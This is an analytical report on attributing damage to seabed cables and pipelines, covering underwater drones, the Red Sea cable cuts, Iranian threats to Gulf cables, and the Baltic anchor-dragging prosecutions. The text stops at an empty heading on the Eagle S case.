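# Uncrewed underwater vehicles and the attribution of attacks on seabed cables and pipelines

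## Cables, pipelines, underwater vehicles and the meaning of attribution

Seabed infrastructure means the telecommunications cables, power cables and pipelines that lie on or under the sea floor. When one of them breaks, its owner and nearby governments have to work out whether somebody attacked it, what did the damage and who is responsible. This is called attribution. Successful attributions so far have relied on evidence from ships, crews and people ashore. An attacker who uses an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV), an underwater craft with nobody aboard, can leave much less of that evidence at the scene.

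### What lies on the seabed

The first submarine telegraph cable ran from Dover to Cap Gris-Nez in France in 1850 and failed within days. A second attempt in 1851 worked, and cables have linked countries ever since. Fibre-optic cables now carry over 99% of the data passing between continents. In *Submarine cables and marine biodiversity*, Calhoun, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) count about 600 cables in service, totalling more than 1.7 million kilometres. SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, passes about 15 million messages a day through submarine cables, for transactions worth over $10 trillion.

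In deep water, a submarine cable is 17 to 21 millimetres across, about as wide as a garden hose. Its glass fibres are as fine as a hair, and TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* describes the rest as layers of plastic and sometimes steel wire. Manufacturers add armour to sections nearer the shore, which can bring the diameter to 50 millimetres, according to an older guide by the ICPC, the cable industry's protection committee. Operators usually bury cables in water shallower than about 1,500 metres, where anchors and fishing gear do most harm, and lay them on the seabed in deeper water. Because this protection is meant to prevent accidents, a vehicle built to work at 3,000 metres could reach the cable where it is thinnest and unburied.

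The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counts over 200 cable breaks a year, most of them accidental. Users seldom notice, because network operators spread their traffic over several cables and shift it when one fails. But the ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience Report of the Working Groups* (2026) identifies small island states and the least developed countries as especially dependent on a few cables. Richer countries can be exposed too. About 99% of Australia's international data flows through only 15 cables, according to its defence minister, whom Leo Miles quotes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Who Cut the Cable?* Some routes also run many cables through one narrow sea. The Red Sea carries 90% of the traffic between Europe and Asia, according to the European Commission's *Security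 and Resilience of EU Submarine Cable Infrastructures* (2025).

Consortia of telecoms companies used to build most cables, but investment has since shifted to large technology companies. The European Commission reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon accounted for 10% of the international capacity in use in 2014 and 71% in 2024, and that large American cloud companies own 90% of the capacity between the United States and Europe. This matters for attribution because the party that first sees a fault and holds the data about it is usually a company. If the cable belongs to a consortium and comes ashore in a dozen countries, it may also be unclear which government is the victim.

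Pipelines are fewer and far stouter. Gassco (2026), the operator of Norway's offshore gas network, lists lines from 16 to 42 inches in diameter, the largest of them more than a metre across. One of those, Franpipe, runs 840 kilometres to Dunkirk. Breaking a steel pipe of that size takes much more force than parting a cable, which shortens the list of things that could have done it. The stakes are large as well. Norway supplied 30.9% of the EU's gas imports in 2025, and around 30% of EU households heat with gas, according to the Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from?*

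The ownership of Norway's gas pipelines is changing. Oil companies and investment funds have shared most of them with the state through a partnership called Gassled, but Offshore Engineer's *Norway Plans to Nationalize Gas Pipelines When Concessions Expire* reported that the government planned to take them over as their concessions ran out. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Factpages* now list the state company Petoro as the sole owner of Langeled, a pipeline to England. An attack on Langeled would therefore be an attack on government property, whereas governments seldom own data cables. Power cables, which connect national grids and bring electricity ashore from wind farms, make up the rest of the seabed infrastructure.

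### Waters, flags and ship signals

Who may investigate a break depends on where it happened. The governing treaty, the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), gives a coastal state sovereignty over its territorial sea, which reaches up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast. The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extends from there out to 200 nautical miles from the coast. In the EEZ, the coastal state has rights over resources such as fish and gas, but foreign ships keep freedom of navigation and other states may lay cables. The high seas lie farther out and belong to nobody. A ship at sea is governed primarily by the law of its flag state, the state where its owner has registered it.

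Calhoun and colleagues estimate that about 74% of submarine telecommunications cables lie within territorial seas and EEZs. This is of limited help to investigators, because a foreign ship in an EEZ does not break the law merely by sitting over a cable. Geoffrey Till, a professor of strategic studies in Singapore, gives the example of the Russian ship Yantar in *Drones, Cables, the Seabed, and the Future of Undersea Operations* (RSIS, 2025). When it appears off Britain with its undersea drones, British forces watch and escort it but do not stop it.

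Ships are fairly easy to track because most large ones broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). If a crew switches AIS off or falsifies the signal, investigators fall back on radar and satellite images. None of these methods works on a submerged vehicle. It sends no AIS signal, and radio hardly travels through seawater.

### Uncrewed and autonomous vehicles

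UUVs differ mainly in how people control them. A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) has a human pilot, who usually steers it through a cable connected to a nearby ship. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) carries out its task using onboard software, without continuous human control. Both are uncrewed because nobody is aboard, but only the AUV is autonomous.

Autonomy also varies in degree. One AUV may follow a list of positions that an engineer entered in advance, while another might use its sensors to find a cable and choose where to work on it. In both cases a person chose the task and launched the vehicle, so there is still someone to identify. Autonomy changes where that person needs to be. A tether connects an ROV to its support vessel, the ship, boat or submarine that carries, launches or recovers a UUV. An AUV's support vessel may have left long before the damage happens.

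Very large UUVs are defined by their size, not by how they are controlled. They approach or exceed the size of a small submarine, and the biggest may be able to leave from a harbour without a support vessel. Till mentions a 45-metre Chinese craft, probably the largest in the world, but adds that it could be a strange kind of submarine. Even an expert cannot always tell from the outside whether anyone is aboard.

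In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Miles worries that uncrewed underwater vehicles hide both who sent them and what they were sent to do. They are also cheaper than crewed submarines, so more states, and perhaps non-state groups, could work on the seabed, which would add to the possible suspects after any break. Miles argues from how the vehicles work and cites no case in which one cut a cable. The mechanism is still plausible, and it affects different parts of an investigation differently.

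### The three links of attribution

Attribution involves answering three questions in turn: whether the damage was an attack, what object caused it, and who sent that object. Each question requires different evidence. To show that there was an attack, investigators have to rule out anchors, nets, landslides and worn-out parts. To identify the object, they need marks on the cable or pipe, wreckage, or a recording of something moving nearby. To find the sender, they have to trace owners, orders, payments and the people involved.

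Work on cyberattacks has produced a similar division. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Herbert Lin separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. On the seabed, too, identifying a vehicle is different from identifying its operator or whoever gave the order. If a hired crew launched the vehicle for somebody else, both could be called its sender. But Lin starts from activity already known to be malicious, which investigators on the seabed have to prove first.

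When a ship damages a cable or pipeline, identifying the ship nearly establishes who was responsible. Investigators then have a name, an owner, a flag state and a crew to interview, although they must still prove what the crew intended. By contrast, they could recover the UUV that cut a cable and still have no idea whose it was.

### Technical, legal and political attribution

Even a complete answer to the three questions has to serve different purposes, each with its own standard of proof. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, distinguish three kinds of attribution. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, uses the same division. Both deal with computers, but the distinction does not depend on them.

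Technical attribution is the forensic work of finding what physically damaged a cable or pipeline and where that cause came from. Legal attribution means meeting a legal test of responsibility, for instance by showing that the people who acted belonged to a state's navy or worked under a state's direction or control. Political attribution is a government's decision to name the culprit.

An invented case shows how investigators can identify the vehicle that cut a cable without learning who sent it. Suppose a data cable stops working in the EEZ of a country called Norland. A repair ship brings up both ends, which show the clean cut of a powered blade. A sonar survey around the break finds a three-metre AUV with flat batteries and a cutting disc, and the metal on the disc matches the cable's armour. Investigators trace the design to a factory that has sold sixty such vehicles to survey firms,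 universities and two navies, some of which have resold theirs.

Technical attribution has gone about as well as it could. Norland knows that it was an attack, which vehicle did it, and who built the vehicle. But somebody has filed off the serial numbers and wiped the memory, and AIS shows no ship within fifty nautical miles that night. The prosecutor has nobody to charge, and the foreign ministry's lawyers cannot connect the vehicle to any state, so legal attribution fails. Norland's intelligence service suspects a neighbour, without much confidence, and two allies have privately asked to see proof. The cabinet attributes the sabotage to an unknown party, so political attribution fails too, though only because ministers chose not to risk naming the neighbour.

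Canada's official position is that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution. Its statement appears in a collection of national positions kept by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Estonia's 2021 statement, in the same collection, calls attribution "a national political decision", though one that rests on technical and legal considerations. So Norland may accuse its neighbour on a suspicion. But as Chen and colleagues point out, political attribution alone cannot justify countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take against a wrongdoer to make it stop. Countermeasures are lawful only if the wrongful act is legally attributable to the state they target.

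### Degrees of deniability

An attacker has deniability when it can deny responsibility and nobody can refute the denial with evidence that others accept. This depends heavily on who has to be convinced. A navy with a secret sonar recording may be certain who was responsible, but an allied government, a judge or a newspaper reader who hasn't heard the recording may not be.

The classic American formula for deniability comes from a 1948 National Security Council directive, which instructed officials to plan covert operations so that the government could "plausibly disclaim" them if they came to light. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that this way of thinking confuses whether the sponsor is apparent with whether the sponsor admits it. In many well-known operations the sponsor was apparent but never admitted its role, which Cormac and Aldrich call implausible deniability.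 British officials had drawn a similar distinction in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if the government's hand "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved", and "deniable" if there was some evidence of official involvement but the government judged that it could get away with denying it in public.

For a cut cable, the scale runs roughly as follows, from best to worst for the attacker. In the best case, the owner logs an anchor fault and repairs it without suspecting an attack. In the second, everybody agrees that it was sabotage, but several states had the means and a motive. In the third, nobody believes the culprit's denial, but nobody can refute it because the case rests only on motive and timing. In the fourth, the victim has proof but cannot publish it without revealing a secret sensor. In the worst case, the proof is public, though the attacker still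 denies everything.

A UUV is probably most useful in the middle of that scale. It doesn't hide motive or timing, so suspicion will tend to fall where it would have fallen anyway. But it can remove the ship's track and the crew's testimony that would be needed to refute a denial, which moves an operation from "deniable", in the British sense, towards "untraceable". Cormac and Aldrich doubt that plausible deniability ever amounted to much, but they rely heavily on paramilitary campaigns, some with secret armies of as many as 40,000 people, which are harder to keep secret than one vehicle and a handful of technicians.

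A denial that convinces nobody can still be useful. Both sides may prefer to maintain it, since an open admission would put the victim under pressure to retaliate. When Britain ran a covert campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s, President Nasser knew enough about it to send the organisers a Christmas card. Denials also confuse news coverage. Cormac and Aldrich write that Western outlets in 2014 respectfully reported Moscow's claims that it had no forces in Ukraine, despite ample evidence that it did.

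Some attackers want the victim to know who was responsible. Till mentions suspicions that fishing boats working for GUGI, the Russian defence ministry's Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research, have cut cables between Svalbard and the Norwegian mainland as a warning, but he gives no proof. If the suspicions are right, complete anonymity would have defeated the purpose, because a warning works only if Norway can guess who sent it.

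## Telling an attack from an accident: the Red Sea cable cuts

When a cable fails, by far the most likely cause is an accident. According to the ICPC's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), telecommunications cables have 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, and people cause 70 to 80% of them by accident, mostly while fishing or anchoring. Natural hazards and technical failures account for most of the rest. Deliberate damage, which includes theft and vandalism, makes up less than 1%, or fewer than two cases a year. The ICPC has no data on sabotage by states but believes nobody has verified a case since the Second World War.

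Global Marine Group, a cable repair company, reports in *Cable faults, climate change and collaboration* that over 25 years fishing caused 48% of faults, anchoring 19%, seismic activity 7% and abrasion 4%, while about 10% were failures of the cable system itself. The ICPC's *Damage to Submarine Cables from Dragged Anchors* (2025) gives a higher share for dragged anchors, about 30% or 60 faults a year. Better tracking may explain part of the gap. When the ICPC used AIS records for a 2011 white paper, it found that anchors did far more damage than the industry had thought. The industry had previously attributed more of the damage to fishing.

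So the statistics combine many individual attributions, some of them guesses. Kent Bressie, the ICPC's legal adviser, said in a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene* (2026) that the committee records causes "where known or suspected". None of these breakdowns lists unknown causes separately, and an attack mistaken for an anchor fault would be counted as one. There are probably few such attacks. In *Is It Sabotage?*, Stronge (2025) gives an average of 199 faults a year from 2010 to 2023, with little variation, even though the world's cable network grew much longer. A large hidden campaign should have raised that number, unless accidents fell by the same amount.

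The public hears about few of these faults. Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* cites a count of 237 publicised faults between 2015 and 2024, or about one in eight at Stronge's average. Many of the others cause no trouble for users, because the industry uses "fault" for any damage that will eventually need a repair. Bressie said that only 52% of the 204 repairs in 2024 involved a fault that had affected service. News coverage therefore shows a small sample of faults, chosen partly because they looked suspicious.

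### Locating a fault

If traffic stops, the operator knows the time of the fault almost to the second. To locate the fault, engineers at a landing station send a pulse of light down the fibre and time the echo from the break. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass, so an echo that returns after four milliseconds comes from 400 kilometres away. If the fibre survives but seawater reaches the copper conductor that powers the cable's amplifiers, engineers measure the voltage from the shore and calculate the distance from the conductor's known resistance. A repair ship then finds the exact spot, usually with an ROV.

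These tests give a time and a place, which the operator can compare with the tracks of nearby ships. ICPC operations manager John Wrottesley told the shipping publication Riviera that member companies routinely use AIS to watch vessels near their cables. This method worked well in February 2012, when three Red Sea cables failed within 12 hours. AIS showed the Liberian-flagged Blue Princess crossing each cable at about the right time. The ship's speed dropped to zero at the last fault, apparently because its anchor had caught on the cable.

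A dragged anchor can break several cables one after another, which may look like a coordinated attack. Off Sicily in 2008, one ship dragged its anchor for 300 kilometres and damaged six cables. Depth is a better clue, because most damage happens in less than 200 metres of water, where ships anchor and trawl. A break at 3,000 metres, with no earthquake or landslide to explain it, would be much stranger. An attacker who wanted the damage to look accidental would therefore do better to use a UUV in shallow, busy water, where there is nearly always a ship that could be blamed.

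Even a perfect match between a ship and a fault doesn't show whether the damage was deliberate. The crew of a large ship may not notice that an anchor has dropped, especially if the bridge is far aft. Stronge writes that it is hard to find the physical cause of cable damage and "even harder to prove intent".

### The Rubymar, February 2024

In November 2023 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of its Red Sea coast, began firing missiles and drones at merchant ships in response to the war in Gaza. In December, a Houthi-allied channel on the messaging service Telegram hinted that submarine cables could be next. The Houthi telecommunications ministry disowned the threat. *Houthi rebels present little threat to undersea cables, US admiral says* (Demarest, 2024), published on 14 February, suggests that American naval intelligence was not very worried. Three cables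 were damaged on 24 February.

Madory reconstructs the events in *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?* Missiles from Yemen struck the Rubymar, a British-owned cargo ship registered in Belize. The crew dropped anchor and abandoned ship, but the anchor did not hold, and the ship drifted, dragging it along the seabed. On the morning of 24 February, while the Rubymar was still adrift, the Seacom and AAE-1 cables failed. A third cable, the Europe India Gateway (EIG), was also cut, but a break in December had already put it out of use. The Rubymar sank on 2 March with more than 41,000 tons of fertiliser aboard.

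Madory, who analyses internet traffic for the monitoring company Kentik, worked out the times without any data from the cable owners. Networks constantly announce to each other which routes they can offer, and a cut cable makes some of those routes vanish. At 09:46 UTC, networks in East Africa lost connections through Tata, a part-owner of Seacom. At 09:51, networks along AAE-1's path towards Asia lost theirs. A Tanzanian bank that depended on both cables lost its routes in the same order. Madory could not date EIG's second cut this way because the cable was carrying no traffic.

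Messages in LINX's *Misinformation in the Red Sea* (2024) show that engineers were still asking one another which cables were down that evening, nearly ten hours after the first failure. Seacom quickly confirmed damage to its cable, but the owners of the other two published no similar confirmation. Many people remembered the Telegram post and suspected the Houthis. The Houthis denied responsibility and, as Fortune (2024) reported, blamed American and British naval forces.

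By 7 March, a trade group that included cable companies in the region considered the anchor the most likely cause, according to TechCentral's *Houthi-sunk ship likely snapped Red Sea internet cables* (2024). WIRED then published an investigation, reposted by GeoGarage (2024), that combined Madory's timings with satellite images of the drifting ship. Fortune judged that the evidence strongly pointed to the Rubymar but was not entirely conclusive.

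The anchor explanation seems right, but the public case for it is circumstantial: a ship with its anchor down was in the area at the right time, and anchors often break cables. The five-minute gap between the breaks allows a further check. A ship drifting at two knots covers about 300 metres in five minutes, so the two cables should be roughly that far apart where the Rubymar crossed them, allowing for some delay while the anchor stretched each one. The cables' owners would know the distance, but the routes are confidential and public maps show them only approximately. Marks on the anchor or the severed ends would be stronger evidence. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) nevertheless reports the anchor as the established cause.

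### Who is responsible for an accidental cut?

If the anchor explanation is correct, the Houthis attacked a ship and the ship's anchor damaged the cables. The crew are hard to blame. UNCLOS requires states to punish people under their jurisdiction who damage cables wilfully or through culpable negligence, but it exempts those who acted only to save their lives or their ship and had taken the necessary precautions. Dropping anchor just after a missile strike fits that exception fairly well.

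The Houthis who fired the missile meant to hit the ship, and nothing suggests they were aiming at the cables. They could still be called negligent. More than a dozen cables run through the Red Sea, crippled ships drop their anchors, and anyone who disables a large ship there should expect that a cable may be damaged. But the damage came only after a decision by the crew and days of drifting, so it was a less direct result of the strike than the flooding of the hold. It seems fairest to hold the Houthis responsible for the damage while accepting that they did not attack the cables.

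On this account, the Houthi denial was accurate in a narrow sense but left out the missile. A government could hold the Houthis responsible without proving anything about their plans for cables, because the attack on the ship was wrong in itself and there was ample evidence for it.

### The cuts near Jeddah, September 2025

There was no stricken ship to explain the next large incident. Internet traffic between Asia and the Middle East slowed from about 05:45 UTC on 6 September 2025. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, blamed failures in the SMW4 and IMEWE cables near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia (Fortune, 2025). Gulf News added a third cable, FALCON, and listed India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates among the countries affected. Madory later identified EIG as the fourth. Microsoft warned customers of delays on traffic through the Middle East but could reroute it,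 and other traffic was unaffected.

Within days, the ICPC's Wrottesley told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that early independent analysis had identified "commercial shipping activity in the region" as the probable cause. Madory's working assumption was that a merchant ship had dragged its anchor across all four cables, some of which lie in shallow water. This was plausible because ships waiting for the Suez Canal often anchor in the Red Sea.

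No later public finding seems to have replaced that early judgement or identified a ship. At the time, neither the Saudi authorities nor the companies managing the cables had acknowledged where the damage was. The explanation is probably correct, but the public evidence for it is weaker than in the Rubymar case, where anyone could check the ship's name and the satellite images. The cable owners may well have an AIS track that settles the matter, but if so, they had good commercial reasons to keep it for a claim against the shipowner's insurer.

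### The theory of Houthi underwater drones

Some people have suggested that the Houthis cut the Red Sea cables with underwater drones. The Houthis have some of these vehicles and had a motive, and an apparent threat had appeared on Telegram. These are reasons to investigate, but they are not evidence that a vehicle touched a cable. Madory noted at the time that those who blamed Yemen never explained how the cables were cut, and wondered whether they meant explosives, divers with cutting gear or a submersible.

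Supporting the theory would require wreckage, a sonar or acoustic recording, cut marks that an anchor could not have made, or a witness to the launch. None of the accounts of either incident contains such evidence. In 2024, the vehicle would also have had to strike, by coincidence, on the same days that an abandoned ship was dragging its anchor through the area. In 2025, a vehicle would have had to travel hundreds of kilometres north from the Houthi coast or operate from a support vessel closer to Jeddah.

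The lack of evidence does not rule out a UUV, because a well-run operation might leave none. But the same applies to almost any cable fault, so when an ordinary cause fits the facts, investigators need some positive sign of a vehicle before they give that explanation much weight.

Rumours of sabotage have been wrong in this region before. In November 2023 the provider YemenNet went offline for several hours shortly after missiles from Yemen targeted the Israeli port of Eilat. People suspected retaliation, but the cable's owner said the outage was due to scheduled maintenance.

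### Threats in the Gulf during 2026

Iran's war with the United States and Israel has since brought more explicit threats. In March 2026, Iranian strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In May, Iranian officials and state-linked media proposed charging fees for cables under the Strait of Hormuz. On 21 October, Yadollah Javani, a senior official in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that Iran could target seven cables there if its own infrastructure was attacked. Two days later, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), cited two unnamed Iranian security officials as saying that detailed plans existed. They did not say how or where Iran would strike.

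Nobody appears to have confirmed a hostile cut in the Red Sea or the Strait of Hormuz during 2026, but some ships have behaved suspiciously. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables* described findings that the Israeli company Windward had given to the Financial Times. Windward had tracked three oil tankers under American sanctions and a small Iranian fishing boat near cables in the Gulf of Oman, where the fishing boat lingered from 21 to 26 October. The vessels sailed normally until they reached a cable corridor, then slowed, circled or switched off their signals. Windward thought this behaviour was consistent with mapping the cables or laying explosives on them.

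This behaviour also fits more ordinary business. Tankers under sanctions often switch off AIS to hide where their oil comes from, and fishing boats loiter while they fish. Windward's stronger argument is that the changes in behaviour began at the cable corridors and that ships waiting nearby for cargo did not act the same way. Still, four vessels are a small sample, and nobody has reported finding a charge or any damage.

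Investigators normally look for ships that were close to a cable in the hours before it failed. If the damage came from a timed charge or an uncrewed vehicle left waiting on the seabed, they would have to search ship tracks from the previous weeks or months. In a busy sea, they would find many ships that had slowed or turned for no obvious reason.

Threats make it easier to blame someone but can also mislead. Stronge argued in 2025 that cutting a few cables is a poor way to send a message, since the industry repairs about 200 faults a year and would hardly notice. Announcing the attack in advance solves that problem for Iran. It will also make the next anchor accident in the strait look like an Iranian attack, much as the cuts of February 2024 seemed to follow through on a Telegram post. A third party could also cut a cable and let Iran take the blame.

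The damage would be mostly regional. Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz, according to TeleGeography's Alan Mauldin. Reuters judged that the Red Sea could be a more significant target, particularly if Iran's Houthi allies helped. Iran has made no public threat against cables there.

### How war delays repairs and destroys evidence

The severed ends of a cable are among the best evidence of what broke it, and a repair ship's crew is usually the first to see them. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) puts the number of ships equipped for the work at about 22 worldwide. A ship has to hold its position at the site, often for days, which makes it an easy target in a war, and insurers may refuse to cover it. In March 2026, only one of the five repair ships run by e-Marine, the company responsible for the Gulf, was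 there.

Getting permission to repair a cable can take longer than the repair itself. Two rival authorities claimed control over repairs off Yemen in 2024. The Houthi telecommunications minister insisted that cable ships needed a Houthi permit, "out of concern for" their safety. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that May that the internationally recognised government had approved repairs to Seacom and EIG but refused a permit for AAE-1 because of a dispute with one of its owners. AAE-1 was still the first of the three to return to service, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Damaged Internet Subsea Cables Repaired in Red Sea Amid Militant Attacks*. The repairs took six months in all. After the 2025 cuts, repairing three of the four cables took five months, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

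Bureaucracy delays repairs in peacetime too. Bressie said that average repair times had doubled since 2012, mainly because of permits and other regulation, and that the longest delay among the 2024 repairs was 947 days. War also makes repairs dangerous, and it does so in the places where an attack is most likely.

The evidence deteriorates while the cable waits for repair. Sediment can fill the furrow left by an anchor or a vehicle, currents and trawlers can move debris, and bare steel corrodes in seawater. The Rubymar and its anchor sank a week after the cuts. The repair crew's job is to restore service, so it hauls up the damaged section, splices in a new one and leaves. This can destroy the remaining evidence unless someone has asked the crew to photograph and keep the broken ends.

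It is often unclear who should investigate the cause of a cut. The ICPC does not investigate causes, and fault data belongs to the cable's owner, who mainly needs the cable working again. In a contested sea, there may be no police force or coastguard that both sides will allow near the site.

An attacker could keep investigators away by preventing repairs. One of the Iranian officials who spoke to Reuters said that Iran would try to prevent repairs after an attack, in order to prolong the disruption. The proposals of May 2026 went further and would have put Iranian firms in charge of maintaining and repairing cables in the strait, according to Scientific American's *Iran's cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*. If Iran then cut one of those cables, an Iranian crew would be the first to handle the broken ends.

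## Tracing damage to a ship and its crew: the Baltic anchor cases

Broken cables are much easier to investigate in the Baltic than in the Red Sea, because the Baltic is shallow, coastguards and police can reach most of it within hours, and repair ships there do not come under missile fire. Between October 2023 and December 2025, investigators in the Baltic linked four merchant ships to damaged seabed infrastructure: the Newnew Polar Bear, the Yi Peng 3, the Eagle S and the Fitburg. Proving what the crews knew was much harder than identifying the ships, and nobody has publicly proved that a government ordered any of the damage.

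### Matching a fault to a ship's track

Once an operator has used fault tests to find when and where a cable failed, investigators can search stored AIS messages for every ship that crossed it shortly beforehand. In the busy Gulf of Finland, there may be several.

A second fault shortens the list of candidate ships. If two cables 24 kilometres apart fail 90 minutes apart, anything that cut both was moving from the first towards the second at about 16 kilometres an hour, or just under nine knots. A ship that crossed the first cable at the right moment but was travelling at 14 knots would have reached the second more than half an hour too early, so investigators can rule it out. After three or four faults, usually only one ship is left.

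If a ship's anchor damaged a cable, the fault should come slightly after the ship crossed the cable. The anchor trails behind the ship on its chain, perhaps by a couple of hundred metres, which a ship at nine knots covers in under a minute. The cable may also stretch or slide along the bottom before it breaks. A fault that came well before the crossing would rule the ship out. A dragging anchor also slows a ship, so one that loses speed in calm weather without a cut in engine power may be towing something.

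This evidence shows only that a ship was in the right place. The AIS record would look the same if some other object had cut the cable just as the ship passed overhead, so investigators also need physical evidence linking the ship to the damage.

### Following the anchor along the seabed

An anchor dragged through soft sediment leaves a furrow, which survey ships can map with sonar and film with an ROV. Investigators then compare the furrow with the suspected ship's AIS track. If the two follow the same path for tens of kilometres, including its bends, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

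After the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia failed in October 2023, Finnish investigators found a trail more than 50 miles (80 kilometres) long. They also found that the container ship Newnew Polar Bear was missing an anchor, and they recovered one from the seabed, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Drops Criminal Charges Against Captain in Baltic Anchor Dragging Case* (2026).

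Large ships usually carry a matching pair of anchors at the bow, so the one still aboard shows what the lost one should look like. The broken chain on a recovered anchor may also fit the links left on the ship. Traces of pipe coating or cable armour on the flukes, the arms that dig into the seabed, would connect the anchor to the damage.

A furrow's two ends mark where the anchor first touched the bottom and where the crew raised or lost it. The starting point is more useful for judging intent. An anchor that came down a few hundred metres before a group of cables suggests intent much more strongly than one that came down in a storm 50 kilometres away.

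Outsiders can't always check this work, even when a case reaches open court. Martin (2026) reported in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* that the Helsinki Court of Appeal rejected several requests for secrecy in the Eagle S case but kept some technical material about the damaged cable sealed until 2050.

### Examining the ship and questioning the crew

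A furrow cannot show whether somebody lowered the anchor or it fell, so investigators need to board the ship to find out. During a voyage, the crew normally secures each anchor in two ways, with a brake on the winch and a separate lock or stopper that holds the chain. If both are in working order, a broken part probably did not release the anchor, but somebody could still have forgotten to engage them.

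Most large ships also have a voyage data recorder, similar to an aircraft's black box, which stores bridge conversations, radio calls, speed and engine orders for a limited time. Investigators want to secure it before new recordings replace the old ones. Logbooks, phones and messages to the shipping company can show what people knew and when.

A ship's crew can also provide evidence. The Fitburg had 14 crew from Russia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, according to a Reuters story in gCaptain, *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea* (2026). Police can question each of them separately about who stood watch, who heard the chain and who spoke to the coastguard, then compare the answers. Someone who had no part in the decision may have little reason to protect the person who made it. The coastguard's record of its radio calls is even better evidence, because the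 crew cannot alter it.

### How much access investigators had

The first three ships make a useful comparison because investigators got very different access to them.

| Ship | Damage | Evidence | Access to the ship | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newnew Polar Bear | October 2023: Balticconnector gas pipeline and telecommunications cables | Seabed trail of over 80 km; missing anchor; anchor recovered from the seabed | The ship left the Baltic; China ran its own investigation | Hong Kong prosecutors dropped the damage charge; the captain paid or owes a small fine for two minor offences |
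| Yi Peng 3 | November 2024: two telecommunications cables, Sweden–Lithuania and Finland–Germany | Ship's track across both cables; signs of a dragged anchor | One visit after a month's wait, led by Chinese officials with Europeans observing | The ship sailed on; Swedish accident investigators could not settle whether the crew acted on purpose |
| Eagle S | 25 December 2024: Estlink 2 power cable and four other cables | Drag of about 90 km; crew's false answers about the anchors | Finnish forces boarded within hours and seized the ship | An appeal court revived the prosecution; no retrial date is public, and the officers have left Finland |

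The Yi Peng 3, a Chinese-flagged bulk carrier, stopped outside any territorial sea in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, and stayed for about a month while European patrol ships watched it. In December 2024, China let Swedish, Danish, German and Finnish officials observe its investigators inspecting the ship, but the Swedish prosecutor could not go aboard. The ship left two days later. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority later could not determine whether the anchor had been dropped deliberately or had been badly secured.

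Cases in which investigators had more access progressed further in court, but four ships, counting the Fitburg, are too few to prove much. The flag state probably mattered too. China is a great power and wanted to handle its own ships' cases. The Eagle S was flagged in the Cook Islands and the Fitburg in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Neither state has much power to oppose Finland over a cargo ship.

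### The Newnew Polar Bear in Hong Kong

Because the Newnew Polar Bear was registered in Hong Kong, the criminal case went there. Mok's *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry promised in October 2023 to help with the investigation, but The Maritime Executive reports that it did not cooperate. In August 2024, a Chinese investigation found that the ship had caused the damage by accident in a strong storm. Both sides therefore agreed on which ship was responsible but disagreed about why it had happened, and the people who could have explained it were mostly Chinese sailors and company staff.

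Mok (2026) reports in *Another Update to the Legal Proceedings About the Balticconnector* that Hong Kong had held the captain since May 2025 on two minor charges and a property damage charge that carries up to ten years in prison. The captain indicated a guilty plea in December 2025 but pleaded not guilty in February 2026. By August, the defence had arranged for 21 witnesses, including three technical experts and six seamen.

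The trial never took place because prosecutors dropped the charge over the damage, which had come to more than $50 million, on 18 November 2026, weeks before the planned start. They considered the evidence insufficient, and local media reported that the authorities had been unable to bring key witnesses from mainland China, according to Demokraatti's *Kaasuputkikatkojaksi epäilty kapteeni vapautui syytteistä* (2026), a news agency story in a Finnish political magazine. The captain admitted sailing without proper anchors and failing to send the company daily reports. The court fined the captain about $500 and ordered deportation to the mainland, which makes it doubtful that anyone will collect the fine. The shipping company paid about $200.

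Mok calls the ending "convenient", and the suspicion is understandable, since Chinese authorities were better placed than anyone to produce witnesses from mainland China. But by then the case had gone through almost a year of hearings, and the captain had spent about a year and a half in custody. It seems unlikely that authorities would go to that much trouble over a prosecution they meant to fail. The public record does not show whether the witnesses refused, disappeared or were never seriously asked.

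The convictions establish that the ship sailed without proper anchors, but no court has decided how it lost one or whether the crew knew the anchor was dragging. Finland identified the ship from the trail and the recovered anchor, but that evidence could not show either.

The defence gave some indication of what a full trial might have brought out. The captain's lawyers said that he had told the company about the lost anchor and had tried to find a replacement in Russia, but that the company ordered the ship to sail anyway because it had a slot with the icebreakers that would take it home through the Arctic. This account may be self-serving, and it concerns what happened after the damage. Still, only a crew can give this sort of lead, which points to particular people ashore and to messages that investigators could ask to see.

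### The Eagle S and the false answer

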